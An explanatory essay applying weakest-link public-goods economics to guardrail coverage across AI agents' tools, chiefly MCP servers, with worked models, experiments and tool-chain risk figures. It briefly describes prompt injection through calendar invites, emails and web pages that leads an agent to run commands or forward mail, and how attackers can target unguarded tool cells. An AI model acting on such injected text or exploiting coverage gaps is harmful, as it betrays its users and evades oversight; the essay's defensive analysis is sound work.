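# Weakest-link economics and the coverage of guardrails across AI agents' tools

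## Agent tools, guardrails and coverage

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop, with limited human input. A tool is a function, program or outside service that the agent can call, such as a shell that runs commands or a calendar. The company that runs the agent builds some of these tools, and outsiders build many of the others. Companies also use guardrails, which are checks or limits outside the model that can block, change or confine what the agent does. A guardrail that runs on one tool, such as a browser, may not run on another, such as a calendar.

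The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Hal Varian studied how the effort people put into a shared defence depends on the way their efforts combine. Protection may equal the sum of everyone's efforts, the largest single effort or, in the weakest-link case, the smallest. An agent whose guardrails cover only some of its tools may be a weakest-link case, depending largely on who can intervene in a tool call and when.

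### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces output such as text, so it needs another program to send an email. That program is the host, the application that runs the agent and connects it to tools. The host collects a list of the available tools and gives the model their names and descriptions. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the host runs the request and returns the result. The model then either requests another tool or answers the user.

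*Tools* (2026), a page of the specification for the widely used Model Context Protocol standard, gives a weather lookup as an example. The tool has a name, a one-line description and one required input, the location. The model calls the tool with "New York", the tool returns 72°F and partly cloudy, and the host passes that text to the model.

The host can refuse a model's request before anything runs, and it can inspect a result before the model reads it. Inspecting results matters because of prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it act against its user's wishes. Web pages and emails can both contain such text.

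The weather example uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Before MCP, every new data source required its own custom implementation, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and in December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), two of MCP's lead maintainers, report more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in 30 days, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier.

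An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. It can run on the user's machine or on somebody else's. The host keeps a separate connection to each server. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host handles consent and security policy. The designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they put the complicated parts in the host.

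Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that MCP servers can publish skills as well as tools. Skills are written guidance for longer jobs. They update along with the server, and the user installs nothing separately. This is convenient, but it also means more outside text reaches the model.

### How many tools there are

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) made the newest and largest count in *Ads for Agents*, as a first step in looking for advertising. They gathered server addresses from directories, package registries, certificate logs and configuration files on GitHub. On 12 November 2026 they sent an opening MCP message to 332,130 of these addresses, and 101,363 responded with a list of what they offered. Those addresses led to 98,542 servers with at least one tool, which offered 1,179,788 tools in total, or about twelve each.

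This count is lower than the total number of servers that exist. Another 159,724 addresses required a login, two of the largest directories blocked the researchers' crawler, and a company's private servers may leave no public trace. The count could still be far higher than the number of servers people use, since an open server may have no users.

The official MCP Registry, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened in preview in September 2025, is smaller and easier to study. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. Afsar then tried to start a random sample of 400 servers that run on the user's machine and come from npm, a large package registry. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange, 13.3% failed because credentials were missing, and 37.5% did not start. Afsar tried each server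 once, so some failures may have been temporary. The median working server offered 8 tools, and the largest offered 300.

A year earlier, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) counted far fewer servers in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They collected 17,630 listings from six marketplaces and discarded more than half as invalid or worthless, which left 8,060 servers. Pouryousef and colleagues searched many more places, so growth explains only part of the increase to 98,542. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reported more than 10,000 MCP connectors available for a single host, Anthropic's assistant Claude.

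Anyone can publish a server in the official registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) pointed out that a server installed from it can use the user's logins, read the user's files and connect to whatever the user's network can reach. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so a host vendor cannot use it to look up what a server's tools were last month.

### Kinds of guardrail

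Guardrails that judge content are mostly classifiers, models that flag harmful or suspicious material. Microsoft lets customers of Foundry, its platform for building agents, run classifiers at four points: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the tool's response, and the final output. An agent's own settings fully override those of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence detection only on input and output, so its tool calls and the tools' responses go unscanned. None of the four points covers the listing step, when a tool's description, written by the tool's author, enters the model's context.

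Permission rules set which tools an agent may use, while human approval makes the host stop and ask before a call runs. The Model Context Protocol specification says a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which makes this a recommendation; a requirement would use "must". *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that 77.2% had controls for turning servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% held a call until somebody approved it. Logging was much more common, at 90.8%, but it doesn't block calls. The sample leaves out products whose code is not public, so these figures could be quite different for the hosts most people use.

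A host could limit its questions to risky calls if it could identify them. MCP has optional labels that a tool's author can use to mark the tool as read-only or destructive. But 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample had no labels, and the specification requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Sandboxes and network limits work without judging content. A sandbox is an environment where a program can reach only approved files and resources, and a network limit restricts the addresses it can contact. Both suit a shell or a server on the user's own machine. They protect much less against a remote server, whose operator can do anything with the data the agent sends. Remote-only servers rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry between Afsar's two counts, so local sandboxes can contain a smaller share of servers than before.

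Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. For example, a server can show callers only the tools they have permission to use. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project tightened the rules in its July 2026 release, including by barring clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. These controls keep impostors out, but they help less when an agent with valid credentials has just read a malicious email, because the harmful call then comes from a legitimate account.

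### Coverage and strength

One request often sets off several tool calls. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of preparing for a meeting, for which ChatGPT may check a calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and read files from Google Drive. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January.

An agent of this kind might have five tools. The host vendor wrote the shell, the browser and the email tool. The calendar connector comes from the calendar company, and the host vendor lists it in a catalogue. The fifth is a community-built MCP server that looks up train times. A volunteer published it in the registry, and nobody at the host vendor has read its code.

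Coverage is the share of an agent's tools, and of the points in a tool call, at which a given guardrail runs. A grid can show this, with a row for each tool and a column for each point. Checks on the user's input and the final output fall outside the grid because they apply to the conversation, not to any one tool. Strength is how often the guardrail stops what it should in the places where it runs.

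Suppose the host vendor has a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful content it scans. The vendor's engineers use it in the two places that worried them most, on shell commands before they run and on web pages after they load.

| Tool | Who built it | Call checked? | Response checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Host vendor | Yes | No |
| Browser | Host vendor | No | Yes |
| Email | Host vendor | No | No |
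| Calendar connector | Calendar company | No | No |
| Community-built MCP server | Volunteer | No | No |

The classifier catches 99% of harmful attempts where it runs, but it runs in only two of the ten cells, so its coverage is 20%. If harmful attempts were spread evenly across the cells, it would stop 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of them. A classifier that catches only 60% but runs in all ten cells would stop 60%. Attackers who know which cells the first classifier doesn't cover will concentrate on those. If they target only those cells, the first classifier stops none of their attempts, while the second still stops 60%.

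That arithmetic assumes each attempt involves a single cell, but real attempts often pass through several. Suppose injected text in a calendar invitation is meant to make the agent run a command. The calendar response is unchecked, but the check on the shell can still catch the attempt. If the text is meant to make the agent forward mail instead, no check applies. A few well-placed checks can therefore stop more attempts than their share of the grid suggests.

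The share also gives equal weight to a train timetable and a shell command, although the shell command could do far more damage. It also depends on which columns are included. With a third column for the listing step, the same classifier covers 2 of 15 cells, or 13%.

Even the number of tools that an organisation's agents can call can be hard to establish. Trent (2026), in *Going Deeper*, described an organisation whose Microsoft 365 admin page showed 122 MCP connections while its security dashboard showed 5 MCP servers. The two screens count different things, and neither is a full list of what the agents can call. An organisation needs that list to work out its guardrail coverage.

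### Who can spend the effort

At least five parties can work on protecting an agent, and they reach different parts of the grid.

The model developer can train the model to resist prompt injection. This training applies to all five tools at once, though strictly it is not a guardrail because it sits inside the model. The host vendor is in the best position to fill cells, since every call passes through the host. The Agentic AI Foundation and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as stewards of the protocol, write the rules for everyone else. For example, the MCP specification says servers must validate their inputs and sanitize their outputs, but volunteers may not follow these rules.

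A tool author can usually protect only one row. The organisation that deploys the agent chooses which tools to connect and how much to spend on settings and approvals, and it is likely to bear much of any damage.

One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude, sells applications that host it and created MCP. But in the row for the train timetable, the tool author is a volunteer with no stake in the host vendor's business. The deploying organisation may never have heard of the volunteer or the protocol's maintainers. Each party spends its own time and money on its work, and the others share in the benefit.

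A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it, and one member's benefit leaves no less for the others. The example agent's safety is partly like this, because a host vendor that blocks a bad calendar request also protects the calendar company's reputation for free.

Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. A volunteer who skips input validation, assuming the host will catch any problem, is free riding, and so is a host vendor that leaves the checking to the volunteer.

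A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. It can still be a poor result for everyone. For example, if checking pays off for the host vendor and the volunteer only when both do it, then it is an equilibrium for neither to check, even though both would be better off if both checked.

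## Hirshleifer's and Varian's models of shared protection

How much the parties free ride depends on the aggregation rule, which turns their separate efforts into one level of protection. For example, three tool authors might spend 2, 5 and 9 days checking what their tools pass to an agent. Under total effort (or summation), the efforts add up, so the agent gets 16 days' worth of protection. Under best shot, only the largest effort counts, so it gets 9. Under weakest link, only the smallest counts, so it gets 2.

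*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, illustrates the rules with a walled city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the sum of the builders' work, the rule is total effort. If the wall's height varies and attackers come over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the rule is best shot. Varian added that many systems mix the three, and an agent's tools almost certainly do. Two scanners reading the same web page are close to best shot, because either can catch a bad instruction. Five tools that could each let such an instruction in are closer to weakest link.

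### The dykes of Anarchia

Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link case in 1983 with a story about Anarchia, a low-lying island. In Brooks's retelling in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant can build a dyke against the rising sea, and the whole island floods once the water gets over the lowest dyke.

Suppose your neighbour's dyke is two metres high. Raising yours from two metres to three gives you no extra protection, since the water will come in next door. Lowering yours to one metre saves some money, but then the water comes in over your own dyke. Your best choice is to match your neighbour. Under total effort, you have an incentive to build less when your neighbour builds more, because each metre they add is one you no longer need to build.

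Brooks reproduces a numerical example of this from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer. Two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. If both do, each gains 1 overall. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. So a player who expects the other to contribute should contribute as well. If each contribution instead gives both players 0.8, whatever the other does, a contributor spends 1 to get back 0.8. Each player then does better by not contributing, even though both would gain if both contributed.

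Under the weakest link, a player who contributes nothing gets no benefit from the other's contribution, which is why Hirshleifer expected free riding to be milder. But in the first game it is also an equilibrium for neither player to contribute, as it was for the host vendor and the volunteer, so each player still has to trust the other to contribute.

Brooks objects that the island is a poor example of the weakest-link rule, because an owner can build a dyke around all of their land, including the inland border. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. Protecting the whole coast together takes four sides' worth of dyke. If one owner walls off their own half, that takes three sides, and the other owner, who can use the inland wall for free, needs only two more. The total is five sides instead of four, but the first owner no longer depends on the second. A sandbox around an untrusted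 MCP server is like the inland dyke. Where a host can build one with little effort, it contains the server's weakness, and the weakest-link rule holds only for whatever the sandbox lets through.

### Varian's model

Varian's version adds costs and probabilities. Each party i chooses an effort xᵢ. A function F combines the efforts into a single number by one of the three rules, and a function P turns that number into the probability that the system works. The party gains vᵢ if it works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

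vᵢ·P(F(x)) − cᵢ·xᵢ

P rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

In the total-effort case, a party adds effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. This happens when vᵢ·P′ = cᵢ, where vᵢ is what party i gains from the system working, P′ is how much the last unit of effort raises the probability that it works, and cᵢ is the party's cost per unit of effort. This condition gives each party a target for the group's total effort, and the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ, has the highest target. Once that party has raised the total to its target, the total is already above everyone else's, so the others contribute nothing.

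In the weakest-link case, a party's effort counts only up to the lowest effort among the others. Party i's best response is therefore the smaller of that lowest effort and x̄ᵢ, the effort it would choose if it alone set the minimum.

When each party matches the others, many outcomes are stable. No party gains by moving alone from zero, or from any other common level up to the smallest x̄ᵢ, which belongs to the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio. Above that level, this party cuts back and the others follow. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew the two-party case while correcting a faulty diagram in the original paper. The two response curves coincide along the 45-degree line until the less willing party's curve leaves it.

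Hirshleifer and Varian both expected the parties to end up at the top of this range, since they all prefer it to any lower level. Varian also showed that the top level is the only equilibrium when the parties move in turn and can see what earlier movers did. The first mover then knows that the others will match any level they find acceptable, so it has no reason to start lower.

A planner maximizing total benefits minus total costs would still set all efforts equal, because effort above the minimum is wasted. The planner would raise the common level until P′ times the sum of the benefits equalled the sum of the costs. This optimum depends on everybody's costs and benefits, while the equilibrium depends only on those of the least willing party.

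### Three tool authors

A convenient function for a worked example is P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which is zero when nobody makes any effort and approaches 1 as effort grows. Each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. P′ equals e^(−x), so a party's preferred level of effort is x̄ = ln(v/c), and reliability at that level is 1 − c/v. A party with a benefit-cost ratio v/c of 10 prefers 90% reliability, and one with a ratio of 2 prefers 50%.

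Suppose a large company, a start-up and a volunteer each write one tool for the same agent. Each values success at 10. A unit of effort costs the company 1, the start-up 2 and the volunteer 5, perhaps because the company already owns the testing equipment.

| Author | Unit cost | Preferred effort | Payoff at best equilibrium (effort 0.69) | Payoff at social optimum (effort 1.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
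| Company | 1 | ln 10 = 2.30 | 4.31 | 6.01 |
| Start-up | 2 | ln 5 = 1.61 | 3.61 | 4.69 |
| Volunteer | 5 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 1.53 | 0.72 |

The best equilibrium is at the volunteer's preferred level, x = ln 2, where the system works half the time. If the company alone raised its effort to 2.30, it would spend another 1.61 and reliability would stay at 0.50. There are also worse equilibria. For example, if all three are at 0.3, reliability is only 0.26, and none of them can raise it alone.

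At the social optimum, 30·e^(−x) = 8, so x = ln(30/8) = 1.32 and reliability is 0.73. Moving there from the equilibrium leaves the volunteer 0.81 worse off and the company and the start-up together 2.78 better off. Their gain is more than three times the volunteer's loss, so they could compensate the volunteer, but this would take a contract, and the three may not know of each other. Varian also studied whether fines or negligence rules could bring the equilibrium to the optimum.

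Even if free riding is milder under the weakest link, as Hirshleifer claims, the group can end up further from its optimum than under total effort. If all three authors had a unit cost of 1, the weakest-link equilibrium and optimum would both be 0.90, so nothing would be lost. With costs of 1, 2 and 5, the weakest-link equilibrium falls short of its optimum by 0.23. Under total effort, the company would supply 2.30 units by itself for a reliability of 0.90, which is 0.07 below the optimum of 0.97. Nobody free rides in the weakest-link case, but the company can't use its low-cost effort to make up for the others.

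Hirshleifer expected the most free riding under the best-shot rule. Varian treats this rule as equivalent to total effort, with the author who has the highest benefit-cost ratio doing all the work. That is one equilibrium in this example. In another, the start-up supplies 1.61 units and the company does nothing. Reliability is then 0.80 and the company gets a payoff of 8, whereas taking over the job would leave it with only 6.70. The company can therefore free ride on the start-up, even though the start-up's effort costs twice as much.

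Only a change in the volunteer's position changes the weakest-link result. A better scanner that halves the company's cost leaves the top equilibrium at 0.50, while one that halves the volunteer's cost raises it to 0.75. All of this assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, studied the case where each party knows only its own cost. They found that lowering the likely costs of even one party benefits all of them, presumably because any party might turn out to be the weakest. They also found that making the parties more alike can lower payoffs, which is surprising because the weakest-link rule seems to reward similarity.

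### Adding more authors

Under weakest link, adding more identical authors changes neither the equilibrium nor the optimum. Ten authors with unit costs of 1 reach the same 0.90 as three, and the optimum is also 0.90. Under total effort, the equilibrium would also stay at 0.90, but the optimum would rise with each added author because more people would benefit from the same work.

Differing costs change this. Suppose a student with a unit cost of 8 adds a fourth tool to the agent. The student's benefit-cost ratio is 1.25, so the best equilibrium falls to x = ln 1.25 = 0.22 and reliability drops from 0.50 to 0.20. Optimal reliability falls only from 0.73 to 0.60. The company's payoff drops from 4.31 to 1.78. A fifth developer with a unit cost of 10 or more would make no effort, and reliability would be zero.

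The organisation that deploys the agent can disconnect the student's tool, which would leave the original three authors much better off. But the model leaves out the tool's benefits, and people connect tools because they want to use them.

Varian shows in general that if parties' costs are random draws from the same distribution, adding parties makes a system less reliable under the weakest link and more reliable under total effort. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both somebody with very high costs and somebody with very low costs. Suppose each author values success at 10 and has a unit cost drawn uniformly between 1 and 9. The average reliabilities in the best equilibrium for each case are as follows.

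| Number of authors | Weakest link, equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum | Total effort, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The optimum under the weakest link stays at 0.50 because it depends on the average cost, which extra draws don't change. The whole decline in the second column occurs because the least willing author sets the level for everyone. To the extent that the weakest-link rule describes an agent, the agent moves down that column as its owner connects tools from new authors.

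### Laboratory experiments

Neither model determines which equilibrium people will reach, and Hirshleifer and Varian argued for selecting the best one. Economists have since tested that choice in experiments with volunteers playing for money.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987; journal version 1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran two-player games under all three rules. When players moved in sequence, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory, with the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under best shot. When players chose simultaneously, by sealed bid, they moved only partway towards the predicted result. The number of players turned out to matter a great deal.

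Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested larger groups in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player picked an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If everybody picked 7, everybody earned $1.30. If everybody picked 1, they earned 70 cents. A player who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 earned 10 cents. The players had identical costs, and everybody picking the same effort was an equilibrium at any of the seven levels. All of them earned the most when everybody picked 7.

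Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that players in groups of 14 to 16 began with widely scattered efforts, and within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the lowest effort, 1. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84% of the players picked the highest effort, 7, straight away, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the original cost returned, 84% were at 1 within five rounds. So the players understood the game well enough, but their recent success did not help them once effort cost something again.

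Pairs did far better with the same payoffs. When the same two people stayed together, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairings every round, efforts varied without a clear trend.

A short calculation shows why the number of players matters so much. Raising your effort from 6 to 7 costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents only if every other player has also picked 7, so it is worthwhile only if you think the chance of that is above one half. If each of the others independently picks 7 with probability 95%, the chance is 95% with one partner. With 15 others, it falls to 0.95^15, or about 46%, and staying at 6 is the better choice. The others can work this out too, which makes them even less likely to pick 7.

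Economists read the later evidence differently. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, say that groups of two and three mostly succeed, while effort in larger groups typically falls quickly to the minimum. In their own experiment, one member of a four-player group chose publicly before the rest. This raised effort in a significant number of groups but left most of them inefficient, which they blame mainly on leaders who chose too low. They also cite an experiment in which a leader read out a prepared statement urging everyone to coordinate, which worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

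Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, are more optimistic. They report that several teams replicated the original collapse with groups of 6 to 14, but they also list changes that improved coordination, including a larger reward for the best outcome, a lower cost of effort, more rounds and smaller steps between effort levels. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it.

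Tool authors have years to adjust and can change their effort in small steps, which should help. But the players in these experiments learned the group's minimum after each round, while the author of a calendar connector gets no such report on the other tools an agent's owner has connected, and may never have communicated with the people who wrote them. The pessimistic results seem closer to tool authors' situation, at least for agents with tools from many different authors.

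The experimenters also told players exactly what each level of effort would bring, whereas nobody knows how much checking is enough to stop the next attacker. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested this kind of uncertainty with 580 students in Vienna, in groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest link, each member had to reach the threshold individually, while under summation the group's total had to reach a threshold ten times as high.

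In some groups, the players knew that the weakest-link threshold was 15 tokens. In others, they knew only that it was between 10 and 20, or between 14 and 16. Before choosing, every player could send the group a non-binding pledge.

| Threshold per person | Weakest link: chance of success | Summation: chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Known, 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

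The differences between the three summation results were not statistically significant. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertainty also reduced success under summation, from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues think their results may differ because their players mostly kept their pledges, but they can't be sure. The collapse in success under the weakest link is much clearer.

Average contributions under the weakest link hardly changed when the threshold became uncertain, but more players gave very little. With a known threshold, 99% of players gave at least 15 tokens. With the wide range of possible thresholds, 17% gave fewer than 15 and 5% gave nothing, and one such player is enough to make a group of ten fail. Average spending on safeguards could therefore look adequate in a weakest-link system that was about to fail.

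Groups with the known weakest-link threshold succeeded 30% of the time in an earlier round without pledges and 90% of the time with them. With the wide range, pledges raised the chance of success only from 2% to 15%.

### Equal effort and unequal tools

In every equilibrium of the pure weakest-link model, all the parties make the same effort, so the three tools in the example end up equally mediocre. The company could check its tool at a fifth of the volunteer's cost and wants three times as much protection, but it still stops at 0.69, as the volunteer does.

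Companies' actual guardrails may vary widely across tools, with heavy checks on shell commands and none on a calendar connector. The model already allows for some tool authors having more money or more at stake than others. These differences in costs and benefits determine how low the common level of protection is, but they don't lead the parties to choose different levels. Any large gap in safeguards between tools must therefore come from something outside the pure model.

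One possible explanation is a failure to coordinate. In Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, the players had identical costs, yet a few gave nothing while most gave 15 tokens or more. But they played without feedback. In the large groups that Van Huyck and colleagues studied, players saw the group's lowest choice after every round, and their choices soon became less spread out as those who had been wasting effort stopped. A company that kept paying for checks with no effect on its safety would presumably notice eventually too, though it might take years.

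A second candidate is that the rule is only partly weakest link. Hirshleifer described a family of rules between weakest link and summation. Each is a weighted sum of the efforts, ranked from smallest to largest, with larger weights on the smaller efforts. For three efforts, weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the weakest link, and weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the sum. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 days combine to 6.75.

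A small amount of this is enough to break the equal-effort result. With only the company and the volunteer, the same costs as before, and a weight of ½ on the larger effort, the company supplies 3.22 units and the volunteer supplies none. Reliability is then 0.80, and another unit from the volunteer would be worth about 2 to them but cost 5. In this example, the two supply equal effort only if the weight on the larger effort is at most 0.2, the ratio of the company's unit cost to the volunteer's. The more the parties' costs differ, the closer the rule has to be to a pure weakest link for them to supply equal effort.

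Real tools could easily fail that test. A check on shell commands can stop an attack that came in through an unchecked calendar, so effort above the minimum still adds protection. Brooks's inland dyke has a similar effect, since a host that isolates one tool has a reason to protect the others properly.

The third candidate is that a single company often decides how much to spend on several tools at once. In both models, each party protects one link and chooses how much effort to put into it. A company that guards many links has no other party's effort to match. It has to divide a budget among its links while an attacker looks for the least protected one, which is closer to the two-player contest in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*.

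## Why one company leaves some of its tools uncovered

The host vendor in the example pays to guard its own shell, browser and email tool, and it suffers if any of them fails, so free riding can't explain gaps among these three. The simplest explanation is that leaving a tool unguarded may do the vendor very little harm, though the amount depends on how failures in different tools combine.

### How tool failures add up

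The weakest-link rule applies to an attacker who can reach all five of the agent's tools, gains the same from each, and knows which ones have no guard. Real attackers may not meet all three conditions. Somebody who can only send the user emails can't attack through the train timetable, and somebody who wants source code gains little from a calendar.

Flaws in the tools themselves combine differently. If each of n tools independently has a probability p of containing a serious flaw, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five tools and p = 0.2, this is 67%. Fixing the first tool lowers it only to 59%, while fixing the last lowers it from 20% to zero, so each fix reduces the risk by more than the one before.

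The expected damage from an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, is a sum over its tools. Each tool adds the number of calls times the chance that a call goes wrong times the damage done when it does. A guard on one tool reduces the amount that tool adds, regardless of what happens with the other tools.

The next table shows how much of the expected harm a company prevents by putting perfect guards on some of five equally used tools.

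| Tools guarded | Attacker picks any tool | Independent flaws (p = 0.2) | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 46% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first two columns, the last guard is worth the most, so if every guard costs the same, the company should buy all of them or none. In the third column, it can judge each guard separately and buy only those worth more than they cost.

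Real agents use some tools far more than others. Suppose the example agent makes 1,000 calls a month: 500 to the shell, 300 to the browser, 120 to email, 60 to the calendar and 20 to the train timetable. One call in a hundred goes wrong, each mistake costs $100, and a guard prevents 90% of them. A guard then saves $450 a month on the shell, $270 on the browser, $108 on email, $54 on the calendar and $18 on the timetable. Suppose also that a guard costs $50 a month for each of the vendor's own tools and $150 for each third-party tool, because a third party may change its data format without warning. The vendor should then guard its own three tools and leave the other two unguarded.

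Those two account for only 8% of the mistakes, but an attacker who can pick any tool would find two out of five unguarded. The vendor's logs probably contain many more mistakes than attacks, so a vendor that sets priorities from its logs could leave those two tools unguarded even if it worries more about attackers.

### Tools whose damage stays contained

Many cases probably lie between the minimum and the sum. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe "weaker-link" goods, an idea they trace partly to a 1993 paper by the economist Richard Cornes. Low efforts count most for these goods but higher ones still help, as in Hirshleifer's in-between rules. Their examples include pest control and protection against computer viruses on a network. They add that on Hirshleifer's island, uneven ground could make a higher dyke useful to its builder even if the neighbour's is low.

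Leaving some tools uncovered is suitable when the damage from a compromised tool stays mostly within that tool. If the worst a hijacked timetable server can do is return false train times, guarding the shell is still worthwhile even if the timetable server has no guardrail. This approach suits a host that limits what each tool can reach better than one that gives every tool the same access.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with one formula:

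G = (Σ βᵢ·gᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here gᵢ is the effort on tool i, βᵢ is its weight, and ρ determines how much the low efforts dominate. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest effort. Suppose a company spends 2, 5 and 9 days checking three tools, each with a weight of one third. The result is 5.33 at ρ = 1, 3.70 at ρ = −1 and 2.23 at ρ = −10. At ρ = −1, another day on the least-checked tool raises the result by 0.96, while another day on the most-checked tool raises it by 0.05.

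With separate contributors, the strict weakest-link rule has a range of equilibria, but each of these in-between rules has only one, in which every contributor puts in at least a little. The formula is therefore better at explaining why safeguards are uneven than why some are missing.

Leaving a link unguarded makes more sense when the first guard brings most of the benefit. In one of Arce and Sandler's numerical examples, each unit of effort costs 2. One unit from one party gives a benefit of 3, and one unit from each of two parties gives 4. A single company that owned both links would gain a net 1 from guarding one and nothing from guarding both. No other combination in the example does better, so the company should guard one link and leave the other open.

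Being able to isolate a tool is another reason not to protect all tools equally. Brooks shows that if one islander wants very little protection, the inland dyke can benefit the island as a whole more than a shared dyke of equal height would. Likewise, a company may do better to confine a tool that is hard to guard than to raise its checks to the standard of the others.

Attackers may also attack only the easiest target. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang call this the weakest-target game in *Secure or Insure?* (2008). They found that separate parties nearly always spend more than is best for the group, because each tries to stay just above the least protected. A company that owns all the targets has no reason to do this, since it gains nothing by diverting an attacker from one tool to another if the damage is the same. If the damage differs, the company would rather have the timetable as the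 easiest target than the shell, which is another reason to leave the timetable uncovered.

### Tools that are safe only apart

Two tools that are safe separately can be unsafe together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a database tool that handles confidential data and a planning tool rated only for internal data. Even though both tools work correctly and follow their own rules, an agent with access to both could copy confidential records into the plan. The paper proposes working out the permissions for the whole sequence of calls while the agent runs, because nobody can know at the start which tools it will choose.

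*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools and repeatedly found problems that involved chains of tools. In some cases, a check on one tool gave little protection because of another tool alongside it. Ordinary code analysis has trouble finding these chains because the model or the user links the tools at run time, and the link appears nowhere in the tools' code. A company could therefore fill in every cell of its coverage grid and still miss a dangerous pair.

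Pynt (2025), a company that sells security products for APIs and MCP, published figures for how quickly this risk grows. The original study, Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, rated popular MCP setups on whether a server processed input from an untrusted source, such as email or web pages, and whether it exposed a sensitive capability, such as access to files or cloud services. A server with both traits counted as high risk.

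By this measure, 9% of single servers were high risk. The figure rose to 36% for two servers together, 52% for three, 71% for five and 92% for ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article about the study, pointed out that Yosef, Pynt's chief security scientist and co-founder, had not disclosed how he calculated the figures for combinations.

The formula for independent flaws comes close if p = 0.2, but it then gives 20% for a single server, more than twice the published figure. With p = 0.09 it matches the single server and falls far short for the rest. A different calculation fits all five figures. Suppose 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% have only untrusted input, 9% have both and 6% have neither. Pick n servers at random, and count the set as high risk if each trait appears somewhere in it. Then 19% of servers lack a sensitive capability, 78% take no untrusted input,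 and the chance of a high-risk set is

1 − 0.19^n − 0.78^n + 0.06^n

| Servers combined | Published | Independent flaws, p = 0.2 | Independent flaws, p = 0.09 | Each trait somewhere in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 17% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 49% | 25% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 67% | 38% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 89% | 61% | 92% |

Yosef very probably did it this way. If so, the figures for combinations come from arithmetic on three percentages, and nobody counted how many real three-server systems were dangerous. Pynt's press release, however, says 52% of them "were found to be at high risk".

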